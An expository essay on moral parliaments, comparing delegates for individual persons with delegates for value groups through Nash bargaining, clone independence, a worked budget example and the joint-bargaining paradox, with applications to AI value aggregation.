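# Delegates for Persons or for Value Groups in a Moral Parliament

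## Moral parliaments and what a delegate stands for

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly that decides what someone should do when values conflict. Its members, called delegates, each pursue one set of values and bargain with one another before they vote. Philosophers devised the idea for a single person who cannot decide between moral theories. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied it to AI systems that have to act for many people who want different things.

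Anyone who sets up a moral parliament has to decide what a delegate stands for. In the philosophers' version, each delegate stands for a moral theory. In a parliament for a whole population, a delegate could stand for one person or for a value group, which is a set of people with similar value profiles who share one delegate or one block of delegates. A value profile describes how much a person cares about each of several values. Ten thousand people who care above all about animals could have ten thousand delegates or a single one, and the choice sometimes changes what the parliament decides.

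### One person's uncertainty

A moral parliament is a way for a person to decide how to act when she does not know which moral theory is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea, which he had been developing with his colleague Toby Ord, in a blog post titled *Moral uncertainty*. The person gives each theory a credence, the probability she assigns to its being true, and each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. This lets less likely theories influence the decision. If she simply followed the theory she found most likely, a theory with 49% credence would count for nothing when another had 51%.

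Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being chosen. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates do not know this. In Bostrom's example, a person has 90% credence in moral egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness. Her parliament mostly serves her own interests. But the utilitarian delegates can give up their say on everything else in return for the one thing they value most, so she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it exactly correct.

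Toby Newberry and Ord gave the fuller statement twelve years later in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), where they named the lottery rule proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, the delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Because even a handful of votes gives an option some chance of winning, a large bloc has a reason to offer small blocs something better than the option they would otherwise vote for. The scheme therefore differs from drawing one delegate at random and obeying her, since the delegates may all have settled on a compromise by the time they vote. Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord then have the delegates negotiate as though a lottery will follow, but decide the vote by plurality. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the designer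 of an imagined one can stipulate that its delegates never do.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a plain prohibition on pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which views with a combined credence of 50% allow. In a parliament of a hundred, sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, but this is an informed guess because the example doesn't quantify how strongly each view opposes each dish.

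They acknowledge that voting on options in pairs can produce cyclical majorities. Suppose three theories each have a third of the credence, and one ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bundling a lifetime of choices into one decision removes the difficulty, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide.

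### From one person's doubts to many people's values

The second use of the parliament grew out of an older proposal about what a very powerful AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that it should carry out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they diverge. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might, he wrote, counter a weak and muddled preference of 60%, so he did not mean a majority vote. In 2004 he left open exactly how the strong preferences of a few would offset the weak ones of many.

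Arbital's explanatory article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, refers to Bostrom's parliament on this point. A delegate who cares enormously about one decision can use most of its limited influence on it. If a small minority of the population strongly opposes cruelty to animals and the rest benefit little from it, that minority should be able to prevent it.

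Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, turned the combination into a design called PCEV, for parliamentarian coherent extrapolated volition. Every living human has a delegate, assumed to represent that person's extrapolated interests perfectly. These billions of delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome, then vote once on what kind of successor AI to build. The single vote is meant to avoid the circles that Newberry and Ord described. Cederborg described the design to criticize it, because it gives leverage to a few people who want others to suffer.

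Credence can't set the weights once the parliament represents many people instead of one. In Bostrom's version, a theory has seats because someone believes it to some degree, and a theory she finds twice as likely gets twice as many. Alice's wishes aren't true or false, so her delegate's weight has to come from something else. The parliamentary version of extrapolated volition gives every living person equal weight, on grounds of fairness and ease of agreement. A commenter on the Arbital page listed alternatives, including weighting people by their present influence in the world, giving equal weight to all humans who have ever lived, and giving future generations a share. What counts as an individual is also unsettled. Yudkowsky raised that question in 2004 and proposed starting with the humans then alive and letting their joint volition decide whether to admit chimpanzees.

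Writers can easily switch from one kind of weight to the other without noting it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recommends that an AI simulate a parliament of "stakeholders representing different values", and compares it to national parliaments, whose seats reflect how many people hold each ideology. A paragraph later, the delegates represent moral theories, and their numbers reflect how likely "we" think each theory is: 40% for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics. The two rules could give very different assemblies, because a theory that most philosophers find improbable may have a billion adherents.

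Other proposals in the AI literature fill the seats differently. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list the people involved in or affected by a situation and then simulate how they would negotiate for mutual benefit. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a parliament of AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, for instance one utilitarian, one deontologist and one defender of common-sense morality. The parliament may act only when agreement is high. Its members represent no constituents, and it has several of them because the same bad argument is unlikely to mislead them all.

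### Bargaining as a formula

Comparing a parliament of persons with a parliament of groups requires a precise model of negotiation. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the debate and the vote with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics based on John Nash's 1950 work. Applying it requires three inputs.

A delegate's utility, written u_i for delegate i, is a number that says how good an outcome is by the lights of the values that delegate pursues. When the outcome is uncertain, the delegate goes by the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The disagreement point is the outcome that delegates assume will follow if they reach no agreement, and d_i is the utility delegate i gets there. The weight w_i says how much the delegate counts. Among all the outcomes that leave no delegate worse off than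 disagreement would, the weighted Nash solution is the one that maximises

(u_1 − d_1)^w_1 × (u_2 − d_2)^w_2 × … × (u_n − d_n)^w_n

This rule raises each delegate's gain over the disagreement point to the power of that delegate's weight, multiplies the results, and chooses the outcome with the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as the weights.

Because the formula multiplies the delegates' gains, an outcome that leaves even one delegate with no gain scores zero and loses to any outcome that gives everyone something. The ranking also doesn't depend on the units of utility. If one delegate's scale runs to a thousand and another's to ten, the larger scale multiplies every outcome's score by the same constant, so nobody has to judge whether Alice's satisfaction is bigger than Bob's. And because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b), the weighted formula is clone independent, meaning that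 dividing a delegate into identical copies that share its weight leaves the outcome unchanged.

The formula also tends to favor compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories and three options. The first option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, the second option is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 0.7 to both. If the disagreement point is worth 0 to both theories, the solution is the third option for any split of credence between 30/70 and 70/30.

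The disagreement point is harder to specify. When a union bargains with an employer, there is a fact about what happens if the talks fail. Moral theories do not really bargain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that there is no such fact for them. The candidates they list include the worst available outcome for each party, doing nothing, and the random-dictator baseline, in which one delegate, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight, decides everything. Cederborg's objection concerns this last baseline. The choice matters because a party with little to lose from failure can hold out for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a rival method, which averages the theories' verdicts by credence and involves no bargaining. But the formula is useful for comparing two designs of parliament because anyone can compute it.

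### A budget, a hundred people and three causes

Suppose 100 people have to divide a budget among three causes, A, B and C. Sixty of them favour A, thirty favour B and ten favour C. Each person's utility is the share of the budget that goes to their own cause, so a supporter of B gets 0.3 if B receives 30%. If they don't agree, nobody spends anything and everyone gets zero.

Give each person a delegate of equal weight, and let a, b and c be the shares of the three causes. Sixty delegates have utility a, thirty have b and ten have c, and the product to maximise is

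a^60 × b^30 × c^10, with a + b + c = 1.

At the maximum, moving a small amount of money from one cause to another cannot increase the product. A small extra amount raises the logarithm of the product at the rate 60/a for A, 30/b for B and 10/c for C, where a, b and c are the causes' shares of the budget. These rates must be equal, so A receives 60% of the budget, B 30% and C 10%.

Other divisions score lower. The Nash score in the table is the hundredth root of the product, a kind of average utility per person that falls to zero if anyone has nothing.

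| Division (A/B/C, in %) | Nash score | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0 | 60 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.396 | 49 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.407 | 46 |
| equal thirds | 0.333 | 33.3 |

The right-hand column shows what a parliament would do if it simply added utilities up: it would hand the whole budget to A.

The result agrees with a general guarantee. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, study the same formula as a way for donors to pool money for charities or public works, with each donor's contribution as the exponent. They report that if all participants contribute equally and some percentage of them value only certain projects, those projects together receive at least that percentage of the budget. Here that means at least 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Because these minimums add up to 100%, they are also the exact shares. The measure of utility is a common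 one. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, also count a voter's utility as the total share going to the causes she approves of.

The zero at the disagreement point is an assumption, and a different one would change the shares. If A were guaranteed 20% of the budget even if talks failed, with the rest unspent, its supporters would bargain only over gains beyond that. The formula would then divide the remaining 80% in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10, giving final shares of 68%, 24% and 8%.

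The example also gives the delegates nothing to discover, such as a fourth cause that everyone likes nearly as well as their own. A lottery that gave the whole budget to A with probability 0.6, to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.1 would give every delegate the same expected utility as the 60/30/10 split, and the Nash formula ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noticed this in a two-cause version of the case and counted it against the formula, since people who want to split a donation are seldom just as happy to toss a coin for it. The tie is more awkward for Newberry and Ord's procedure, because delegates who believe a lottery will decide the vote have no reason to prefer the split to voting for their own cause. If they all vote for their own cause, plurality gives A everything. The budget example therefore uses the Nash formula and takes the split as its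 solution.

The alternative to one delegate per person is one delegate per value group, with a single negotiator for the sixty supporters of A, one for the thirty who favour B, and one for the ten who favour C. Replacing several people's delegates with one delegate for their group is called pooling, and here it shrinks the assembly from a hundred members to three. Equal treatment of persons fixed every exponent in the parliament of persons, but in the parliament of groups someone has to choose the three exponents, and could set them by group size or make them equal. The supporters of each cause in this example also agree with one another completely, so it is obvious who belongs together and what their delegate should want. Both are less obvious in real populations. The question is when the two parliaments reach different results, and how far apart those results are.

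## When copies of the same delegate change the result

The sixty supporters of cause A want the same thing, so they are the easiest people to pool. They could have sixty delegates with one unit of weight each, or a single delegate with sixty units, bargaining for A. The rule that turns the delegates' utilities and weights into an outcome determines whether the two arrangements lead to the same decision.

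### Dividing a delegate under the Nash formula

In the parliament of persons, each supporter of A contributes a factor of a, A's share of the budget, to the Nash product. Sixty supporters together contribute a^60, the same as a single delegate with weight 60. Because the weighted formula is clone independent in this way, the two parliaments rank all outcomes alike and both choose the 60/30/10 split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this point about an agent who divides her credence between two identical copies of one moral theory.

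Copies of a delegate have to share the original's weight if the result is to stay the same. Suppose that each of the three causes sends one delegate and every delegate has weight 1. Maximising a × b × c gives each cause a third of the budget. If A's supporters send two delegates, each with weight 1, the product becomes a² × b × c, and A's share rises to half. The economist Ehud Kalai had pointed out that, under the unweighted formula, a player can often obtain more by posing as two players with the same interests. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) takes up this weakness.

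Copying players also explains where the weights in Nash bargaining come from. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the weighted solutions are exactly those produced by replicating players in the unweighted formula. On that reading, a weight of 60 means 60 identical players.

Some proposals use the unweighted formula and account for credence elsewhere. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine that each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of a person's money equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives don't agree, each spends its own share as it likes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant apply the unweighted Nash formula to any gains from trade, and remark in a note that the difference from the weighted formula is unimportant for their purposes.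 It is also unimportant in the budget example, because the representatives would spend 60%, 30% and 10% on their own causes, and no deal could make one of them better off without making another worse off.

The difference appears when the representatives can trade, as in one of their cases. Jane, who is giving away her savings, has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in anti-natalism, the view that creating people harms them. Spending all her savings on a fertility charity is worth 10 to the utilitarian representative and −10 to the anti-natalist, and spending them on a contraception charity is worth the reverse. Spending them all on malaria nets is worth 3 to both. If each representative spent half the savings on its favourite charity, the donations would cancel out and both would get 0, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

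Now let Jane distinguish ten versions of total utilitarianism that agree about everything in this case, and give each 5% credence. The disagreement point stays where it was, because the ten representatives together still own half the money and would still spend it on fertility. But the unweighted product now contains ten utilitarian factors and one anti-natalist factor. If f is the share for the fertility charity and the rest goes to nets, the product is

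(3 + 7f)^10 × (3 − 13f),

which reaches its maximum when f is about 17%. With still more versions f would climb towards 3/13, or 23%, where the anti-natalist gains nothing from the deal. If the exponents were Jane's credences, nets would receive everything however many versions she distinguished.

### Favourite theories, votes and scores

Copies cause the most trouble for My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most likely. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. She then distinguishes ten subtly different varieties of utilitarianism and finds them equally plausible, so each gets 9%. Egoism is now her favourite theory, and the rule may require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong. Without some account of what counts as one theory, the rule gives no stable answer, because dividing the favourite more finely could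 always put another theory ahead of it.

The equivalent rule for a population is to obey the largest value group. In the budget example, A would get everything. But the organiser might sort A's sixty supporters by their reasons for supporting it and find three groups of twenty. B's thirty supporters would then be the largest group, and B would get everything even though nobody had changed their mind about the budget.

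Newberry and Ord argue that a moral parliament escapes the problem because its delegates can vote as individuals. On their account, it doesn't matter whether ninety delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten varieties that "all have the same views on this choice". The claim holds for that case, but it depends on the varieties agreeing. Suppose instead that the ten varieties recommend ten different charities, that the parliament can fund only one, and that the ten egoist delegates vote to keep the money. Without a deal, each charity gets nine votes and the egoists win with ten, so utilitarianism loses in the same way as it did under My Favourite Theory.

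Negotiation may prevent it. If the delegates for each variety think the other charities nearly as good as their own, all ninety have good reason to agree on a single charity. If they think the other charities worthless, they have nothing to offer one another, and their numbers would count together only if someone had grouped them into a single "utilitarian" delegation beforehand and told it what to want. So a parliament doesn't need an account of how to tell theories apart when the theories are copies of one another, and it may not need one when they are close enough for their delegates to strike a deal. Because delegates trade votes across issues, two delegates are copies only if they agree on how much each issue matters as well as on their first choice.

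Under proportional chances voting, sixty delegates who are real copies of each other, with one vote each, give A a 60% chance in the imagined lottery, and so does one delegate with sixty votes. If A, B and C each had one delegate with one vote, A's chance would be a third. Newberry and Ord rely on similar arithmetic in a footnote about fractions. A theory with half a percent of credence would be due half a delegate, so they suggest enlarging the whole parliament until every theory has a whole number of delegates, which doesn't change the chances.

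They do not specify how delegates negotiate, though, and negotiation could lead to different results for sixty copies of a delegate than for one delegate with sixty votes. The sixty copies might promise twenty of their votes to one compromise and keep forty for another. The single delegate can match every such deal only if the rules let it divide its votes.

Copies also don't change the result when the parliament adds up scores. Newberry and Ord point out that averaging the theories' verdicts by credence is in effect a parliament where every delegate scores each option, nobody bargains, and the highest total wins. Sixty identical delegates add as much to each total as one delegate with weight 60, so both parliaments give A the whole budget. If each cause had one delegate and the organiser left out the weights, the total would be a + b + c. That equals 1 for every way of spending the full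 budget, so they would all tie.

### Equal fractions of the best attainable gain

Copies also have no effect under a rule that ignores the number of delegates. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces some of Nash's assumptions about two-person bargaining and reaches a different solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have obtained. The definition extends to more than two parties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list the solution as an alternative to the Nash formula but do not pursue it.

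In the budget example, each delegate's best outcome is for their cause to get the whole budget, a gain of 1. The solution gives every delegate the same fraction, t, of that gain. With three delegates, this means a = t, b = t and c = t, and since the shares add up to 1, each cause gets a third. With a hundred delegates, sixty of the equations are a = t, thirty are b = t and ten are c = t, so each cause again gets a third. The result would be the same if A had ninety-eight supporters and B and C had one each. Since the two designs of parliament agree here, a supporter of A who expected the sixty to count for more than the ten would object to both.

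*Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* shows that even this agreement depends on what the copies receive. When the budget funds a cause, all sixty supporters enjoy the same a. But suppose the hundred people are dividing money to keep for themselves. The most each person could get is the whole sum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 1%, and the sixty together get 60%. If three delegates bargain for the three groups instead, each group gets a third, so each member of the largest group gets 0.56% of the money and each member of the smallest gets 3.3%. *Replication invariance on NTU games* (Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, 2001) also distinguishes conflictual from non-conflictual replication, and extends both to games where some of the players can make a deal without the rest.

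Weights could make the result depend on group size again. Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, analyses a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for parties of unequal power. The simplest such version makes each delegate's fraction of its maximum gain proportional to its weight. Three group delegates with weights 60, 30 and 10 would then get 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget for their causes. If the same groups were instead represented by a hundred personal delegates with weight 1 each, each cause would still get a third, so the two designs would now give different results.

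Suppose only A's delegate is divided, into sixty copies with weight 1 each, while the delegates for B and C keep their weights of 30 and 10. The shares must then be in the ratio 1 to 30 to 10, so A's share falls from 60% to 1/41, about 2.4%. The weighted Nash formula avoids this because the exponents on the copies' identical factors add up to 60.

### Duplicate delegates and duplicate options

Voting theorists have studied a property called independence of clones since the 1980s, but their clones are candidates, not voters. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) opens with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Two Republicans, one running as an independent after losing the primary, took 95,519 and 86,923 votes, and the Democrat won with 116,677. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting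 rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone changes neither whether someone from the set wins nor whether any given candidate outside it wins.

Plurality voting fails the test. In an example from Berker and colleagues, twelve voters choose among b, c and two clones, a1 and a2. Five voters rank a clone first, but they split three to two, so b wins with four votes. If a2 withdraws, a1 wins with five. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice. Under this rule, a1 wins whether or not a2 runs.

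Yet nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. The single transferable vote reliably elects one of the clones but can pick the wrong one. Composition consistency, the stricter property in the title, requires a rule to choose the best clone from the best set. Berker and colleagues prove that it implies independence of clones and that most well-known clone-independent rules they examine lack it. A form of the Ranked Pairs method that breaks ties with one fixed voter's ballot is composition consistent, but it treats that voter differently from the rest. They also give a procedure that makes any rule that treats candidates alike composition consistent. It collapses each set of clones into a single candidate, runs the rule on these, and then runs it again within the winning set. The procedure resembles pooling, except that it merges options and leaves every voter's ballot in place.

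A parliament can contain duplicate options as well as duplicate delegates. Suppose that A's delegates propose three nearly identical plans for spending everything on A, and each plan gets twenty votes. In a plurality vote, B's thirty votes would beat each of them. In a lottery with proportional chances, the three plans would still have a combined chance of 60%. Duplicate options don't affect the Nash formula either, because a duplicate has the same score as the original. Clone independence in a parliament concerns duplicate delegates instead, and a rule may be unaffected by one kind of duplicate but affected by the other.

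Duplicate voters raise a separate worry, which is that someone could gain by voting under several names. Computer scientists call a voting rule that prevents this "false-name-proof". An impostor who registers twice gains weight, but a delegate gains nothing from being copied if the copies share its original weight. In an election, a second voter who agrees with the first is ordinarily a different person, so the second vote should change the totals.

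### Near-copies

Exact copies are rare outside of examples, and a voting rule that is independent of exact clones may not be independent of approximate ones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) defines two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being clones. It proves that with four or more candidates, none of the clone-independent voting rules it examines is also independent of approximate clones, however close they are.

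Research on training language models has produced a more encouraging result, again for options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses the comparisons to fit a reward function that gives every answer a score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call such an algorithm robust to approximate clones if the change in scores from adding an answer shrinks to zero as that answer approaches an existing one. They prove that the standard algorithm is not robust. It ranks answers by how often they win on average against the other answers in the data, so if the data contain many versions of one answer, beating that answer counts many times.

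Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They prove that the algorithm with these weights is robust, provided that similar answers are worth similar amounts to every annotator and that the data reflect the population's true rates of preference. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, but 0.395 of that belongs to the near-copy and only 0.025 to the original. This hardly matters for two answers with nearly the same score, but a person would have grounds for complaint if their delegate lost most of its weight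 because a similar delegate was added.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested both algorithms on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, using simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the standard algorithm gave its highest average reward to art instead of romance, while the weighted algorithm's rewards stayed about the same. This was one constructed case with a single prompt, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in real training data.

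*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) later developed weights for points in Euclidean space, as a way to combine overlapping benchmarks. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended such weights to any space where one can measure distance, with social media posts as their main example. If an attacker adds 900 variants of a message to a feed of 100 posts and the platform shows all posts equally often, the variants make up 90% of what users see.

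Their simplest method links all posts that lie within a chosen distance of each other. Posts with exactly the same set of links, counting each post as linked to itself, form a class. Every class gets equal weight, split equally among its members. The method averages the results over all distances up to a cut-off. Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's gain that depends on how far the variants differ from the original message, but not on how many variants there are. The guarantee is weak for large feeds because the limit grows with the square of the number of original posts. If the average gives all distances equal importance, then for 100 original posts the limit falls below 100% of the feed only when the variants' distance from the original message is less than 1/20,000 of the cut-off.

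Applying this method to people's delegates would change how much weight each person gets. In the budget example, the hundred people can be placed at three points, one for each cause, with each point at distance 1 from the others. If the cut-off is below 1, there are three classes at every distance, so each cause gets a third of the weight, and one supporter of C weighs as much as six supporters of A. If the cut-off is 2 and all distances count equally, half of the range is above 1, where everybody is linked to everybody and all hundred people have equal weight. Averaging over the whole range gives A 46.7% of the weight, B 31.7% and C 21.7%. The cut-off may look like a technical setting, but it would determine how much the number of supporters affects a cause's weight.

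Discounting near-copies makes sense for posts because one operator can easily produce thousands of them. It would also make sense for delegates if nobody could tell real people from fake accounts. But a method that treats agreement among sixty real people as redundancy needs further justification.

### Four conditions for agreement

A parliament of groups becomes a parliament of persons if each group's delegate is divided into one copy per member, and each copy has the utilities and weight of that member's own delegate. The two designs always reach the same decision when four conditions hold. They can also agree when the conditions don't all hold, as they did under the unweighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

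1. The members of each group are identical in the respects that the rule uses. For the Nash formula, they must rank all outcomes and all lotteries over outcomes in the same way. They need not care equally strongly, since the formula ignores the units of utility. When the rule adds up scores, the scales have to match as well.

2. The group's delegate has weight in proportion to the number of members, which is called headcount weighting. A's delegate then has weight 60, and each of its sixty copies has weight 1.

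3. The rule is clone independent. The weighted Nash formula and the weighted sum of scores qualify. My Favourite Theory does not, and neither does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with weights proportional to headcount.

4. Pooling leaves the disagreement point where it was. Suppose that if talks fail, a lottery picks one delegate to decide everything, and every delegate has the same chance. In the parliament of persons, A's supporters can count on an expected 60% of the budget. In the parliament of groups, each cause's delegate has one chance in three, and the only division that leaves none of them worse off than the lottery is equal thirds. A's share falls from 60% to 33.3% even though its delegate still has weight 60 in the Nash formula. The random-dictator baseline avoids this, because its chances follow the weights.

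## How much weight a group's delegate should carry

A designer who replaces sixty delegates with one has to decide how much weight that delegate should carry. Headcount weighting gives it the weight of sixty people, while equal group weighting gives it the same weight as every other group's delegate. Economists and political scientists have defended both rules and several in between. The choice affects how much each member of a large group counts, and whether people can gain by splitting their group or merging it with another.

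### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose three people can share a sum of 1 if they all agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. The Nash formula gives each of them a third. If two of them team up and bargain as one party, the formula gives each of the two parties a half, so the outsider's share rises to a half and the teammates' shares fall to a quarter each. The game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that bargaining as a group can hurt the members in this way, and economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox.

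The same thing happens in a moral parliament with equal group weighting. If two people favour cause A and one favours cause B, pooling A's two supporters into one group lowers A's share of the budget from two thirds to a half.

Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, proposed a version of the Nash solution for bargaining between groups, and it has the paradox. One of the properties behind it sounds like a description of a good delegate. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, explain that if the members of a group are all alike, one of them can bargain for the rest, and each member should receive what this representative would obtain for herself. In the three-person case, a representative who obtains x uses up 2x of the money, because her teammate must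 get the same, and the outsider gets 1 − 2x. The two-party Nash product, x × (1 − 2x), is largest when x is a quarter. The paradox arises because this product has only one factor for the two teammates. If the representative's factor were squared, x² × (1 − 2x) would be largest when x is a third, and the paradox would disappear.

Bergantiños and colleagues also give five properties that only this group solution satisfies together. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, they observe that the ordinary Nash solution has all of them except coalitional symmetry, which requires groups dividing a fixed sum to receive equal totals, whatever their size. Anyone who accepts all five properties therefore has to count groups. Someone who rejects only coalitional symmetry may count persons, but could also choose a rule between the two.

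According to *Bargaining and membership*, by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, Chae and Heidhues explained the paradox in terms of "rights to talk". People who bargain separately each have such a right, but a team has only one, so outsiders benefit when a team forms. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga then ask who would stay in a group if each member could leave and bargain alone. They prove that if members leave or rejoin whenever they benefit from doing so, membership eventually stops changing. In the three-person case, this happens once the team has broken up, because either teammate can raise her share from a quarter to a third by leaving.

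Bergantiños and colleagues consider the paradox less important when nobody can leave their group, such as when countries, viewed as groups of local governments, negotiate over greenhouse gases. People in a moral parliament may also be unable to leave, since the designer assigns them to groups. Fixed groups would be stable, but a supporter of A could still complain that she counts for less because more people agree with her.

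### When merging pays

Dividing a fixed sum is a case of pure bargaining, in which nobody can achieve anything unless everybody agrees. Chae and Heidhues found that forming a group doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining but can in other situations. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) analyses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis that shows both possibilities.

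On their own, persons 1 and 2 can each secure 1, and person 3 can secure about 2.69. Together, the three can secure 0.5 more than the sum of these amounts. In one version of the example, persons 1 and 2 can produce the whole extra 0.5 without person 3. In the other, each of them has private information and an incentive to misreport it, so they can produce none of the extra without person 3. The example gives each person their Shapley value, which is the average amount they add when the players join in random order. A variant called the Owen value covers bargaining between groups.

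When persons 1 and 2 can manage without person 3, merging raises their payoffs from 1.219 to 1.250 each, because as a team they keep the entire 0.5. If they bargained separately, either might make a deal with person 3, and she would get part of the 0.5. When they need person 3, merging lowers their payoffs from 1.135 to 1.125 each, because the team has to share the 0.5 equally with her. Its two members then gain 0.25 between them, compared with 0.27 if they bargained separately.

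The budget example is pure bargaining, because every cause gets nothing if the talks fail. Its groups therefore can't gain the way persons 1 and 2 did in the first version. They might be able to in a parliament where some delegates could carry out a deal without the others.

### Keeping the right to talk

Vidal-Puga removes the paradox from this example by changing who makes the offers. In each round, one randomly chosen member of every group proposes a division for everybody, and the rest of her group must approve it. One group's proposal is then chosen at random, and it passes only if everyone outside that group accepts it. If somebody refuses, there is some chance that the proposing group drops out and its members get only what they could secure alone. If the group doesn't drop out, the bargaining starts again.

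In an earlier version of this mechanism, every group had the same chance in the draw. In the new version, a group's chance is proportional to its size, so each person is equally likely to make the final offer. The team that needs person 3 now gets two thirds of the extra 0.5 instead of half, so its members end up with 1.167 each, more than they would get separately. In the division of a fixed sum, a team of two would get two thirds, so its members would neither gain nor lose by teaming up. The published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012), reports that the paradox disappears in all convex games, which are games where a player adds more to a coalition the larger it already is.

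His rule also rewards a group for members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people can produce 1 together and nothing apart, so they split it equally. Person 2 then teams up with a third person who adds nothing to what anyone can produce. The team has two of the three rights to talk and gets two thirds of the total, with 7/12 going to person 2 and 1/12 to the newcomer. Person 1's share falls from a half to a third. Vidal-Puga defends the result with an everyday example from the economists Hart and Kurz, in which a bargainer who has to check with a spouse may get a better deal because the other side has two people to convince.

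Headcount weighting raises a similar problem in the budget example. Suppose twenty people who want the budget spent but don't care how join the population, and the organiser puts them in A's group. A's delegate then has weight 80 out of 120, and A's share rises from 60% to 66.7%. In a parliament of persons, their twenty delegates would multiply the score of every division of the full budget by the same number, so A would still get 60%. A designer who weights groups by headcount therefore has to leave out of each group's count anyone who doesn't share the group's concern.

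A larger group doesn't automatically have more bargaining power. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, where each group needs a supermajority of its own members to ratify the deal. A group's total share doesn't depend on how many members it has, but it rises with the size of the supermajority the group requires. A designer who wants larger groups to have more influence has to write that into the parliament's rules.

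### A family of weights

Equal group weighting and headcount weighting belong to a single family of bargaining solutions. Each solution in the family has a constant α ≥ 0 and gives a group of c people bargaining power proportional to c^α, so equal weighting has α = 0 and headcount weighting has α = 1. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise the family with an axiom called Consistency and a few invariance and monotonicity properties. In bargaining theory, consistency usually means that if some parties leave with their agreed shares, the others would divide the rest as before. Invariance properties require the solution to stay the same under some change to the problem, such as a change in the units of utility. Monotonicity properties require that an improvement in some respect never makes a party worse off.

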